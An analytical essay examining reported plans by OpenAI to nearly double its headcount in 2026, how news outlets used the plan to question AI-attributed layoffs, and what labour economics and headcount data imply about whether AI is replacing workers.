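# What OpenAI's 2026 hiring plan shows about layoffs blamed on AI

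## The March 2026 reports and the argument drawn from them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in late 2022 set off the current wave of business spending on artificial intelligence. In early 2026 a number of large technology companies cut jobs, and executives often said they needed fewer people because AI could now do part of the work. On 21 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was planning to nearly double its staff by the end of the year. Within days several news sites and commentators had contrasted the plan with the layoffs. The contrast raises the question of whether AI is really replacing workers elsewhere, or whether employers are using it as an excuse, if the company that makes the technology needs thousands more people.

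### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. OpenAI meant to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tetley's (2026) summary for Bloomberg, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI had also taken new offices, bringing its San Francisco space to more than 1 million square feet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude* also cited the report's figure of around 12 new employees a day.

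Some of the recruits would do what people at OpenAI call "technical ambassadorship". According to TechSpot, OpenAI places these specialists inside a customer's organization to guide how it adopts and adapts OpenAI's tools. The data-analysis company Palantir popularized this approach. The role fits the motive that most of the coverage gave for the plan, which was to compete for business customers with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

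OpenAI had not confirmed any of this. Palyekar, writing for Reuters on the day of the report, could not verify it, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg got an immediate reply from the company. An OpenAI spokesman spoke to the Financial Times, but the remarks that other outlets repeated were about customer data, not hiring. Another reason for caution was that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in January of slower hiring. TechSpot labeled its story "Rumor mill". Nearly four months later, BTW Media (2026) still described the 8,000 figure as a reported plan that OpenAI had neither publicly committed to nor reached.

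### Headcount, displacement and AI washing

The figures of 4,500 and 8,000 are headcounts, meaning the number of people OpenAI employs on a given date. Going from 4,500 to 8,000 is an increase of 3,500, or 78 percent. To reach 8,000, OpenAI would also have to replace anyone who left. If 500 people left (a hypothetical figure), it would have to hire 4,000.

The "dozen a day" is probably a headcount figure too, although TechSpot presented it as a rate of hiring. Dividing 3,500 by the 285 days between the report and 31 December gives a little over 12. If so, the true rate of hiring would have to be higher to make up for departures, and as BTW Media noted, neither the target nor OpenAI's list of vacancies gives any information about those.

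The argument compares OpenAI's hiring plan with AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused them. These employers usually claim displacement, in which machines now do work that people once did, so the company needs fewer people for the same output. Much of the argument about OpenAI depends on the phrase "for the same output".

Blaming AI for job cuts that a company would have made anyway is called AI washing. Altman used the phrase in February 2026 at a summit in India. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he did not know the exact percentage, but thought that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do" and that AI really was displacing some workers too. Altman had an interest in making both claims, because the first takes some of the blame for lost jobs off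 his industry and the second advertises what its products can do.

Others have suggested causes for the layoffs besides AI. Fortune (2026) pointed to the hiring spree that followed the pandemic. Amazon, for example, doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, told Fortune that companies were using AI to cover for poor results in a period of cautious consumers and geopolitical tension.

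Altman's phrase "would otherwise do" shows why this is hard to settle. To know whether AI caused a layoff, one has to know what would have happened to the same jobs without AI, and nobody observes that. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs and blames AI, but would have cut 700 without it. AI then accounts for 300 of the cuts and is an excuse for the other 700, yet the announcement would look the same if AI had caused all of them or none. A company might also cut staff to pay for data centers, in which case AI is a cause of the cut even though it hasn't taken over anyone's work.

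The same difficulty applies to OpenAI, though the March coverage rarely addressed it. The company reportedly wanted a staff of 8,000, given the AI tools it had. Without those tools, it might still have wanted 8,000. Or it might have wanted 10,000 to get the same amount done, in which case AI would have reduced the number of people it needed by 2,000 even as its headcount nearly doubled. Nothing in the reported plan indicates which is more likely.

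### The argument in a weak and a strong form

Most of the coverage hinted at an argument and left readers to complete it. There are at least two ways to do so, and they differ a lot in what they claim. The weak form goes like this:

1. Some companies say they are cutting jobs because AI now does part of the work.
2. OpenAI has at least as much access to capable AI as those companies do, and knows at least as well how to use it.
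3. OpenAI nevertheless plans to raise its headcount from about 4,500 to about 8,000.
4. So having capable AI does not, by itself, lead a company to employ fewer people.
5. Therefore a company that points to AI has not yet explained its layoffs, and some of these explanations deserve doubt.

The strong form uses the same facts to reach a conclusion about the whole economy:

1. If AI were replacing workers, a company with the best access to AI would be employing fewer people.
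2. OpenAI has that access.
3. OpenAI plans to employ many more people.
4. Therefore AI is not replacing workers, and the layoffs that employers attribute to it have other causes.

The strong form of the argument is logically valid, but there is a problem with its first premise. Displacement means needing fewer people for the same output, and OpenAI was planning to increase its output, with more products and more customers. A company in that position can need fewer people for each piece of work and still need more people in total. The argument also generalizes from one employer to all of them. BTW Media commented that a company growing this fast is an important case but "not a sample of the world economy". The new jobs may also differ from the ones lost. A call-center worker whose employer has automated the calls gets little help from a vacancy for a researcher in San Francisco.

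The weak form requires much less, since its fourth step needs only one growing company with excellent AI, and OpenAI is one. But the earlier steps support only the first half of the conclusion, that the layoffs are not yet explained, and not the second, that the employer's explanation is probably false. That AI does not always shrink a workforce is a reason to ask each employer for more detail, but it is not evidence that any particular employer is lying. A company with flat sales and real savings from AI might cut jobs for exactly the reason it gives. Showing that its explanation is probably false requires evidence about that company, for instance that it had over-hired in 2021 or that the software it credits was not yet in use when it cut the jobs.

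Both forms of the argument also depend on a plan. If OpenAI had ended the year with 5,500 people, it would still have grown, and the fourth step of the weak form would still hold. But the contrast that made the story striking would have been much smaller.

### Which form the outlets defended

Futurism, a technology news site, came closest to spelling out the argument. Its article of 25 March opened with the layoffs and then said that OpenAI's plans, "if confirmed", could be a "striking counterpoint" to the idea that companies no longer rely on human staff. This is a cautious version of the weak form of the argument. The idea it challenges is also rather easy to dispute, since an employer can believe that AI has replaced a tenth of its workforce without believing that it can operate without staff.

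Elsewhere in the article, Futurism went further, calling the executives' claims about AI contentious and saying that the technology's "persistent shortcomings" undermined them. This argument does not depend on OpenAI's hiring. If AI cannot do the work, it cannot be the reason the workers went, which would support something near the strong form. But Futurism was judging the tools available in March 2026, and the writer did not name the shortcomings or connect them with the jobs that companies had cut. Futurism also read the hiring spree as a sign that OpenAI was alarmed by its competitors. That may well be right, but it weakens the counterpoint, because hiring in a hurry when rivals are gaining gives little information about how much work AI can do.

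Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), published on 22 March, contrasted the plan with a weak US labor market in which more companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, "often citing AI as the reason". It did not question whether they were right to cite it. It added a Goldman Sachs forecast that the AI boom would increase demand for workers with AI skills, and noted that data centers were creating construction jobs. Its point was that AI can remove some jobs and create others at the same time, so it defended neither form of the argument.

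Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) is far from supporting the strong form of the argument, and anyone who cites the bank for new jobs also has to count its estimates of job losses. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, expected more demand for people with AI skills, but he also expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers over a transition of about ten years. He already saw some displacement among call-center workers, graphic designers and management consultants. Across the US economy as a whole, the bank found no significant change in the mix of jobs that it could attribute to AI. A month later, Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated that AI had lowered US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the past year.

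*OpenAI to double workforce to 8,000 amid industry layoffs* (2026), from the telecoms and data center trade publication Capacity, went further than Semafor. It listed Amazon, Salesforce, Meta, Ericsson and Oracle among the companies cutting jobs, quoted Altman on AI washing, and concluded that jobs were "not simply disappearing, but being reshaped". This is the weak form of the argument, with the added theory that specialized positions replace routine ones. The theory is reasonable enough, but OpenAI is an odd example of it, because Capacity wrote that companies were building "smaller, more skilled teams" and OpenAI is growing from 4,500 people to 8,000.

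Capacity's March article also used Altman's answer selectively. It included his remark that some displacement was real but left out his forecast, which made him seem more sceptical than he was. In the full answer, which Capacity had printed a month earlier in *OpenAI CEO* (2026), he expected more real displacement over time and thought the effect would become "palpable" within a few years.

Other outlets reported the same plan without drawing a lesson about AI from it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* noted that other technology companies had been laying people off "year after year" while OpenAI was doing the opposite, but did not mention AI as a cause of the layoffs. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* did not mention the layoffs. It linked much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents (programs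 that carry out tasks on their own), because fitting such a system into a customer's business takes hands-on work on site. If so, many of the new employees would install AI at other companies, and their number could rise even as AI reduced the staff those companies need.

In one case, whoever republished the story seems to have added the contrast with layoffs. The copy of the Reuters dispatch that a local radio station carried does not mention layoffs. *OpenAI to Double Workforce to 8,000 by End of 2026* (Palyekar, 2026), another reprint, has the same text under an introductory line that calls the new hires "a counterpoint to the dread of AI-based job cuts".

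Outsource Accelerator's *Robots Need Colleagues Too* came closest to the strong form of the argument, that AI is not replacing workers. The site serves the outsourcing industry, which depends on human labor and so has an obvious stake in the answer. The article found it ironic that OpenAI was hiring people to teach other companies how to use AI, and said the machines "still need a lot of people around them". But its opening paragraph also blames OpenAI's products for "mass layoffs across industries", so even this article does not argue the strong form consistently. Kennedy, in *Why the OpenAI Hiring Surge Signals a Crisis of Professional Control*, rejected the inference outright. The plan to hire 3,500 more people, Kennedy wrote, "does not disprove the story of AI capability"; it suggests that a language model is only the core of something much larger.

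OpenAI's stated position does not fit the strong form either. In *AI at Work* (2025), a policy document published five months before the hiring report, the company predicted that AI would create new jobs and change others, and that "some jobs will disappear".

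## Economic theory: why a company can automate work and still hire

A company that automates work can end up with more staff or fewer, depending mainly on how much labor the machines save and how much more the company sells as a result. Economists have studied this for two centuries, and their models help readers judge how much they can learn from a hiring plan like OpenAI's.

### Displacement, scale and new tasks

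In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. They call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect, which on its own always lowers the demand for labor.

Automation also makes production cheaper. If the company passes the saving on to its customers, they buy more, and the company needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. For a single company or industry, economists more often call it the scale effect. The third part of the theory is the reinstatement effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines.

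For example, a software company that automates its answers to simple customer questions needs fewer agents to handle them, which is displacement. Because support is now cheap, the company might start offering it to customers on its free plan and send their harder questions to human agents, which is the scale effect. It might also hire people to check the automated answers and correct the material behind them, a job that didn't exist before.

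Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, surveyed the theory and evidence and concluded that some forces always work to replace lost jobs, but that no one can assume in advance they will replace all of them. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is especially bad for employment, because it removes just as many tasks but gives customers little reason to buy more.

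New tasks have been a major source of jobs over long periods. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about three in five US workers in 2018 had job titles that had come into use since 1940. But the pace at which new tasks appear varies. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

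### The role of demand

In *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (2018), the economist James Bessen argues that automation's effect on employment depends largely on demand. In textiles, steel and cars, employment grew for decades before falling, even though machines were sharply reducing the labor needed for each product during the growth years. Bessen suggests that early buyers had large unmet wants, so lower prices greatly increased sales. Once most people had enough cloth, further price cuts sold little more of it.

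Suppose labor is a company's only cost, wages stay the same, and output per worker rises by a factor of *g*.

1. Each unit now takes 1/*g* as much labor as before. If the price falls in proportion to the cost, it drops to 1/*g* of its old level.
2. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity sold by about 2 percent. If *e* is constant, a price of 1/*g* times the old one multiplies sales by *g*^*e*.
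3. The number of workers needed is the quantity sold divided by output per worker. It therefore changes by the factor *g*^*e* / *g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1).

Employment rises if *e* is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is 1. If output per worker rises by half (*g* = 1.5) at a company with 1,000 workers, the price drops by a third and the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold, compared with before | Workers needed |
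|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 times | 816 |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 1,500 |

So the same technology raises employment by half in one market and cuts it by about 18 percent in another.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company gives a task to AI when computing and human time for review and correction together cost less than having a person do the task. Suppose AI takes over 40 percent of the tasks in an office job, and checking its work takes a sixth of the time those tasks used to take. Each unit of output then needs two-thirds as much labor, so output per worker rises by half, which corresponds to *g* = 1.5.

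That is a large gain compared with those in experiments so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of studies of individual tasks that found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings and usually 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces, though models have improved since. A 20 percent gain would raise employment by 20 percent if the elasticity were 2 and reduce it by about 9 percent if the elasticity were 0.5.

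Good estimates of *e* for office work are scarce. In April 2026, a month after the hiring report, OpenAI's economists tried to fill the gap with *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). They used one of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate, for each of some 900 occupations, how much more of its output people would buy over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Estimated demand was among the most elastic for software developers and graphic designers, and among the least elastic for firefighters. Combining these figures with other measures, they estimated that 12 percent of US jobs could grow because of AI, 18 percent were at higher risk of automation in the short term, and 24 percent might see employment decline as the work was reorganized.

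If these estimates are roughly right, the theory predicts hiring at a company full of software developers, but not in most of the labor market. The estimates are rough, though, and Richmond calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework and warns against treating the model's answers as causal evidence. The model's elasticity figures for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45 (ignoring the minus sign), while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites for comparison found 0.72. Graphic designers also fit the estimates poorly, because Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs already saw some displacement among them. Either demand for their work is less elastic than the model estimated, or the extra demand had not yet arrived.

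### Where the simple formula fails

The least realistic assumption is probably that prices fall proportionally as output per worker rises. A company with little competition can keep the saving as profit. If the price doesn't change, neither do sales, and the company in the example needs only 667 of its 1,000 workers, whatever the elasticity.

Labor is also rarely the only cost. Suppose it makes up half of the company's costs, and the other half (rent, equipment, computing) stays the same for each unit sold. If output per worker rises by half, the price then falls by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 44 percent, which is less than the 50 percent rise in output per worker, so employment falls by 4 percent. The same elasticity produced 500 extra jobs in the simple formula. An elasticity above 1 therefore doesn't always protect employment.

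Timing also matters, because a company can cut staff in weeks but may need years to find customers for a larger output. Esposito and Zhang built this delay into their model. Automation causes no overall loss of working hours in the model if products can expand instantly. If expansion takes time, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, which is closer to how companies have adopted AI, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These figures depend on the simulation's settings, but it doesn't take a precise model to see that job losses at existing companies can appear early even when the eventual effect on employment is small.

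The formula also treats AI as a tool that makes each worker more productive, but AI agents can instead fill whole positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labor market in which AI systems and people compete for the same openings. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula gives rising employment at that value. It rose by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 with 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, but the cases differed in whether companies grew enough to put the AI systems into new positions or used them to replace existing staff. At an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for more lost jobs than layoffs did (13.0 against 8.6 in an average run), so even a correct count of AI layoffs would miss most of the displacement.

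Despite these problems, some direct evidence supports the mechanism. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) that AI strongly reduced companies' demand for labor in the tasks it could do, but had a modest effect on overall employment. Companies that adopted AI became more productive and wanted more workers for other tasks, which offset the losses in the exposed occupations. Workers also fared better when AI affected only a few of their tasks, because they could move their effort to the rest.

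### Why a seller of AI is a poor test of its buyers

OpenAI both uses and sells AI, whereas most of the companies in the layoff stories matter here as users. A company that makes self-checkout machines will hire engineers, fitters and salespeople if supermarkets order a lot of machines. Its growth doesn't mean that cashiers' jobs are safe, and if anything, the orders are a bad sign for them.

This is a standard point in research on automation. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of the literature, lists suppliers of the equipment or inputs a new technology needs as one source of new jobs, since they may need more workers as the technology spreads. The technical ambassador jobs in OpenAI's plan are an example.

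Mariacristina Piva and Vivarelli found a similar split in data from before the current AI boom, covering manufacturing and services in 11 European countries from 1998 to 2011. Spending on research and development, which mostly goes into new products, was associated with higher employment, though only in medium- and high-tech industries. Investment in equipment and other capital, which mostly changes how a company makes its existing products, was associated with lower employment. These categories do not match sellers and buyers exactly, since many companies spend on both. Still, OpenAI spends heavily on new products, while a bank that buys an AI system for its call center is changing how it provides an existing service.

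Companies that buy AI also face different demand from OpenAI, which was selling a fairly new product into a fast-growing market in early 2026. When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the number of claims still depends on how many accidents its customers have, and cheaper processing doesn't increase it. With an elasticity near zero, if output per worker rises by 50%, the insurer needs about a third fewer claims staff, unless it finds them other work.

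### Why one growing company says little about total employment

Even if OpenAI were an ordinary user of AI, its growth could come at other companies' expense. When a company cuts its prices, some of its extra sales add to the industry's total and others are taken from competitors. Demand for one company's product is therefore usually more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, so automation can raise employment at the company that adopts it while lowering employment across the industry.

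*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted industrial robots increased their total employment. The study covered 55,390 firms, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and accounted for a fifth of all manufacturing employment. Their productivity rose, and production workers became a smaller share of their staff. But they took business from competitors, and the overall link between robots and employment was negative. MIT News reported that hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at firms that adopted robots, while a rise of 20 percentage points in an industry's use of robots led to a 3.2 percent fall in its employment.

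A reporter who had visited only the companies that adopted robots would have found them hiring, and might have concluded that robots were not replacing workers. The French case also makes the weak form of the argument about OpenAI somewhat less novel, because the argument's fourth step, that having the technology does not by itself lead a company to employ fewer people, was already well supported for robots.

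Some further effects of automation don't show up in any single company's staff count. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that each expect to win customers by automating more than their rivals. If they all automate equally, none gains market share, but each has cut its wage bill, and the workers who lost those wages have less to spend as customers. The model is purely theoretical, and it allows that consumers may benefit from lower prices.

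It is also normal for new companies to grow while old ones cut jobs, whether total employment is rising or falling. Esposito and Zhang studied US employment as computers spread. Between 1978 and 1998, companies founded in 1978 or later added about 43 million jobs, while older companies lost 5.7 million. Some of this would happen even without new technology, because the older group could lose companies but not gain any.

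### How far the hiring plan should move a belief

An observation is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If it is about equally likely either way, it should barely change our confidence in the claim.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is replacing workers generally, meaning across many employers and not just a few. Suppose also that a plan like OpenAI's has a probability of 0.8 if AI is doing this and 0.9 if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured them, but they fit a fast-growing seller of AI, which would probably be hiring in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the belief after hearing of the plan should be

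0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47.

The belief falls from 50 percent to 47 percent, but even the direction of the change is open to dispute. If AI is replacing workers at OpenAI's customers, those customers have a strong reason to buy more of it, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to hire. Someone convinced by this argument might swap the two numbers, and the plan would then raise the belief to 53 percent.

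With the original numbers, a plan for no growth in staff would have changed the belief that AI is replacing workers more than OpenAI's actual hiring plan did. The belief should have risen from 50 to 67 percent, because a no-growth plan would be twice as likely if AI were replacing workers (0.2 against 0.1). A plan to cut staff while sales kept climbing would have been even stronger evidence.

Evidence from companies that buy AI could move the belief much further. A study could compare companies that adopted an AI system with similar companies that had not yet done so, and check whether the adopters went on to employ fewer people in the affected jobs, with no matching gains elsewhere in the industry. Suppose the probability of finding this result repeatedly across several industries is 0.7 if AI is replacing workers generally and 0.1 if it isn't. Finding it would raise the belief from 50 percent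 to 88 percent, while looking carefully and not finding it would lower the belief from 50 percent to 25 percent.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes close to this design. It examined large multinational companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The dates when the companies' existing software contracts came up for review affected when they adopted Copilot, so the study used those dates to separate the tool's effect from other differences between companies. The companies adjusted by hiring fewer people, mainly fewer beginners in coding jobs, rather than by dismissing staff. This is far better evidence about companies that buy AI tools than OpenAI's plan is, but according to the paper, the results do not capture total employment, partly because adopters may take market share from other companies.

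If a company blames AI for closing a support team, it would help to know how many requests the software now resolves without a person, and whether the company has since hired people for the same work in a country with lower wages. A company that had really automated the work would be unlikely to make those hires.

### The reply that AI's maker should need fewer people

The commentators could fairly reply that if AI could do most office work, its maker should be the first company to need fewer people. OpenAI can use its models before anyone else, pays no supplier's markup on them, and employs the people who know best how to use them. Much of its work is office work, such as writing code, answering customers and preparing sales material. If OpenAI still wants to add thousands of people, it must believe they can do some work better or more cheaply than its software can.

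OpenAI's growth does not fully answer this, because the scale effect creates jobs only if each additional unit of output still requires some human labor. If AI could do a job from start to finish, with nobody checking the result, a company could sell ten times as much and hire no one. The elasticity formula does not apply in that extreme case, because no human tasks remain for the extra demand to multiply.

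The reply is therefore right that the hiring plan is good evidence against a strong claim, that by early 2026 AI could do nearly all office work more cheaply than people. If that claim were true, the probability of such a plan might be 0.1, and if it were false, 0.9 (again, illustrative numbers). Someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance would then lower it to 10 percent. The plan also ran to the end of the year, so OpenAI's managers had to allow for models they had not yet released. They evidently did not expect those models to make the new recruits unnecessary by December.

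But AI can replace many workers without coming close to doing all office work. Suppose AI took over 80 percent of the work in every job at a company. Each person could then produce five times as much, and a company that wanted ten times its previous output would need to double its staff. The word "most" in the reply obscures the fact that a company growing fast enough would still need more people to do the remaining work.

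The jobs also differ in how much they need a person. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary of Richmond's work, gives several reasons why an occupation might survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, including that customers may want to deal with a human or an institution may require someone to be accountable. Both reasons apply to a specialist who persuades a large bank to change how it operates, but much less to someone who resets passwords over the phone. The bank can do without the second worker once it has software that resets passwords reliably, and OpenAI could supply that software while still lacking enough specialists to send to the bank.

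## Staff counts and job adverts: what OpenAI planned and did

At a livestreamed town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow", because it expected to do much more with fewer people (Tarre, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, the Financial Times reported the plan for 8,000 staff, which was close to the opposite. Either the March plan was compatible with what Altman had said, or OpenAI's managers changed course quickly. If they changed course, their reasons affect how much we can learn about AI from the plan.

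### From slower hiring to 8,000 staff

In January, Altman said OpenAI should "hire more slowly but keep hiring" to avoid layoffs. He did not want it to recruit aggressively, discover that AI could do much of the work, and then have to lay people off. Tangermann, in the Futurism article *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, suspected that the real reason was money. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter, its subscriber growth was stalling, and it planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centers.

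Altman cited AI as a reason to hire fewer people while other executives were citing it as a reason to cut jobs. Outsiders had the same difficulty checking his claim as they had checking theirs.

On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The report of the hiring plan appeared three weeks later. AI had not become less capable since January, so any labor savings Altman expected then were still available in March, but the shortage of money was much less pressing. This fits Tangermann's explanation better than Altman's, though it is far from proof. OpenAI was also losing new business customers to Anthropic during those weeks, which gave it a reason to hire even if AI was saving as much labor as Altman hoped. And the plan may already have existed in some form when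 he spoke.

### Comparing the plan with OpenAI's past growth

A company that nearly doubles its staff could still be slowing down, if it used to grow even faster. The calculation goes like this:

1. In late 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had 770 employees, up from 375 that February. Suppose the count dates from November 2023. By 21 March 2026, 28 months later, the reported headcount was 4,500, which is 5.84 times as many.
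2. Twenty-eight months is 2.33 years. The growth factor for one year is therefore 5.84^(1/2.33) = 2.13, which means growth of 113 percent a year.
3. Going from 4,500 to 8,000 is a factor of 1.78 in 285 days. Over a full year, the same pace gives 1.78^(365/285) = 2.09, or 109 percent.

On these figures, the plan would keep OpenAI growing at almost exactly its old rate. Moving the date of the 2023 count by a month in either direction changes the past growth rate by only about 5 percentage points. The date of the 4,500 count matters more. People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026) treated the whole increase as growth for the year, which is correct only if OpenAI already had 4,500 people on 1 January. If it did, it reached 4,500 sooner, so its past growth was faster than 113 percent.

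It may well have started the year with fewer. The Information gave the headcount as "more than 3,000" in an organization chart updated on 26 November 2025. The last row of the table below assumes 3,500 at the start of January, which is only a guess between the two reported figures.

| Assumption about the count | Past growth per year | Planned growth per year | Past additions per day | Planned additions per day |
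|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 on 21 March 2026 | 113% | 109% | 4.4 | 12.3 |
| 4,500 on 1 January 2026 | 131% | 78% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 3,500 on 1 January 2026 | 105% | 129% | 3.5 | 12.3 |

The second row gives Altman the most support. Growth does slow, from 131 to 78 percent, but companies usually grow more slowly in percentage terms as they get larger, with or without AI. Measured in people, the planned pace of hiring is at least double the earlier pace in every row. Since Altman spoke of hiring "more slowly", the number of people seems the more natural measure, and by that measure the plan contradicts him.

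The two are consistent if Altman meant that OpenAI would grow more slowly than it would have without AI. But nobody outside OpenAI can check such a promise, and most listeners would not have understood him that way.

### How many people OpenAI employs now

OpenAI had not published a total staff count by early December 2026, and no major news organization appears to have reported a new one since March. *OpenAI*, The Information's organization chart, gave the figure as "roughly 4,500" on 26 March (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026) and still used those words after an update on 16 July. The Information probably did not update the figure in July, since a company in the middle of a hiring drive is unlikely to have added no one in four months.

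A prospectus for a stock market listing normally includes an employee count. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026, according to Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. An official count may therefore not appear until 2027.

That leaves estimates from data vendors, which differ by thousands. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies and their vacancies, listed 7,000 employees in July 2026, up 90 percent in 12 months. It took both numbers from another vendor, Workforce.ai. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* estimated 10,021 in June, which would mean OpenAI had passed its target six months early.

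Vendors like Revelio generally count the people who name a company as their employer on public professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, then try to correct for workers who have no profile. The resulting count can be too high or too low. Some people never update their profile after leaving, contractors often list the client as their employer, and some people probably list OpenAI because they build things with its products. Matching employer names to legal entities is also difficult. Revelio's large total is for the "OpenAI Foundation", which it classifies as a financial services company, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives only 464 staff for a separate entity.

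Revelio's older figures show how large the error is. For the end of 2023 it estimated 3,124 employees, about four times the 770 that The Information had reported. For the first quarter of 2026 it estimated 8,532, about 1.9 times the 4,500 that the Financial Times reported. In June 2026 it counted 682 people in Northern Europe, which normally includes Britain and Ireland. OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London that April and just over 100 in Dublin in July, so Revelio's figure is again about twice the reported total for the two cities, unless OpenAI had several hundred other employees in the region.

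Revelio's June figure can be roughly corrected in two ways. If it was still 1.9 times the true number, OpenAI had about 5,300 employees. If it was too high by about 4,000 people, as in the first quarter, OpenAI had about 6,000. Adding the same number of employees each month to grow from 4,500 in March to 8,000 in December would have brought OpenAI to about 5,700 by the end of June. So OpenAI may have been roughly on course in the middle of the year. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the March figure and doesn't cover the second half of the year.

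The trend in Revelio's estimates is perhaps more useful than the totals. OpenAI's estimated annual headcount growth rose every quarter, from 44 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 76 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A dramatic slowdown in hiring in early 2026 should have lowered that rate. Some people who joined in the spring had presumably accepted their offers before Altman spoke, and profiles appear with a delay, but these effects should have been fading by June.

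Other vendor figures are too unreliable to use. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gave a total of 2,659 employees in April but, on the same page, listed 5,012 in New York.

Filed accounts are much more reliable, but they cover only part of the company and come out late. Ingham reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's British subsidiary had employed an average of 110 people during 2025. The average for a growing company is lower than its headcount at the end of the year. According to the accounts, each employee cost about £2.3 million, including share awards. OpenAI would hardly pay that much for work its own models could do, but share awards make up most of the sum, and pay this high is a poor guide to the market for ordinary office workers.

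### What the jobs are

OpenAI's own job adverts are the best evidence of the kinds of people it wanted to hire. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026, a couple of weeks before the hiring report. They sorted the roles by type and compared each type's share of openings at OpenAI and Anthropic with its share a year earlier.

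Go-to-market roles, meaning jobs in sales, marketing and customer support, had grown from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's vacancies and were now the largest category. Research accounted for 7 percent. The share of go-to-market roles had also risen at Anthropic, from 17 to 31 percent, so the shift probably reflects the state of the market more than anything specific to OpenAI.

Go-to-market roles' share of OpenAI's vacancies rose by 10 percentage points. Technical jobs helping customers put AI to use accounted for 6 of those points, rising from 11 to 17 percent of all vacancies. Other go-to-market jobs, including conventional sales, rose from 7 to 11 percent.

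According to the study, OpenAI had 21 open roles connected with designing its own chips. These were 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total. On that basis, around 200 were for go-to-market roles and around 50 for research. Smaller groups included 15 jobs on a consumer device, 10 on the coding tool Codex and 7 in robotics. Robotics engineers work on a product that OpenAI doesn't yet sell, so this kind of hiring has little bearing on whether AI can do the company's existing work.

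Seven hundred listings would be far too few for a plan to add 3,500 people if each listing meant one job, but Denain and Hutcheson warned that a single advert can lead to one hire, ten or none. They also pointed out that adverts show the jobs a company is trying to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 vacancies might already be large or might not exist yet. FirstIn, a small job-board tracker, provides some support for the first warning. Its *OpenAI hiring trends* found in August that an advert for a safety researcher had been open for 3.2 years and one for a data engineer for 2.9 years. Either those posts are very hard to fill, or OpenAI reuses the same adverts.

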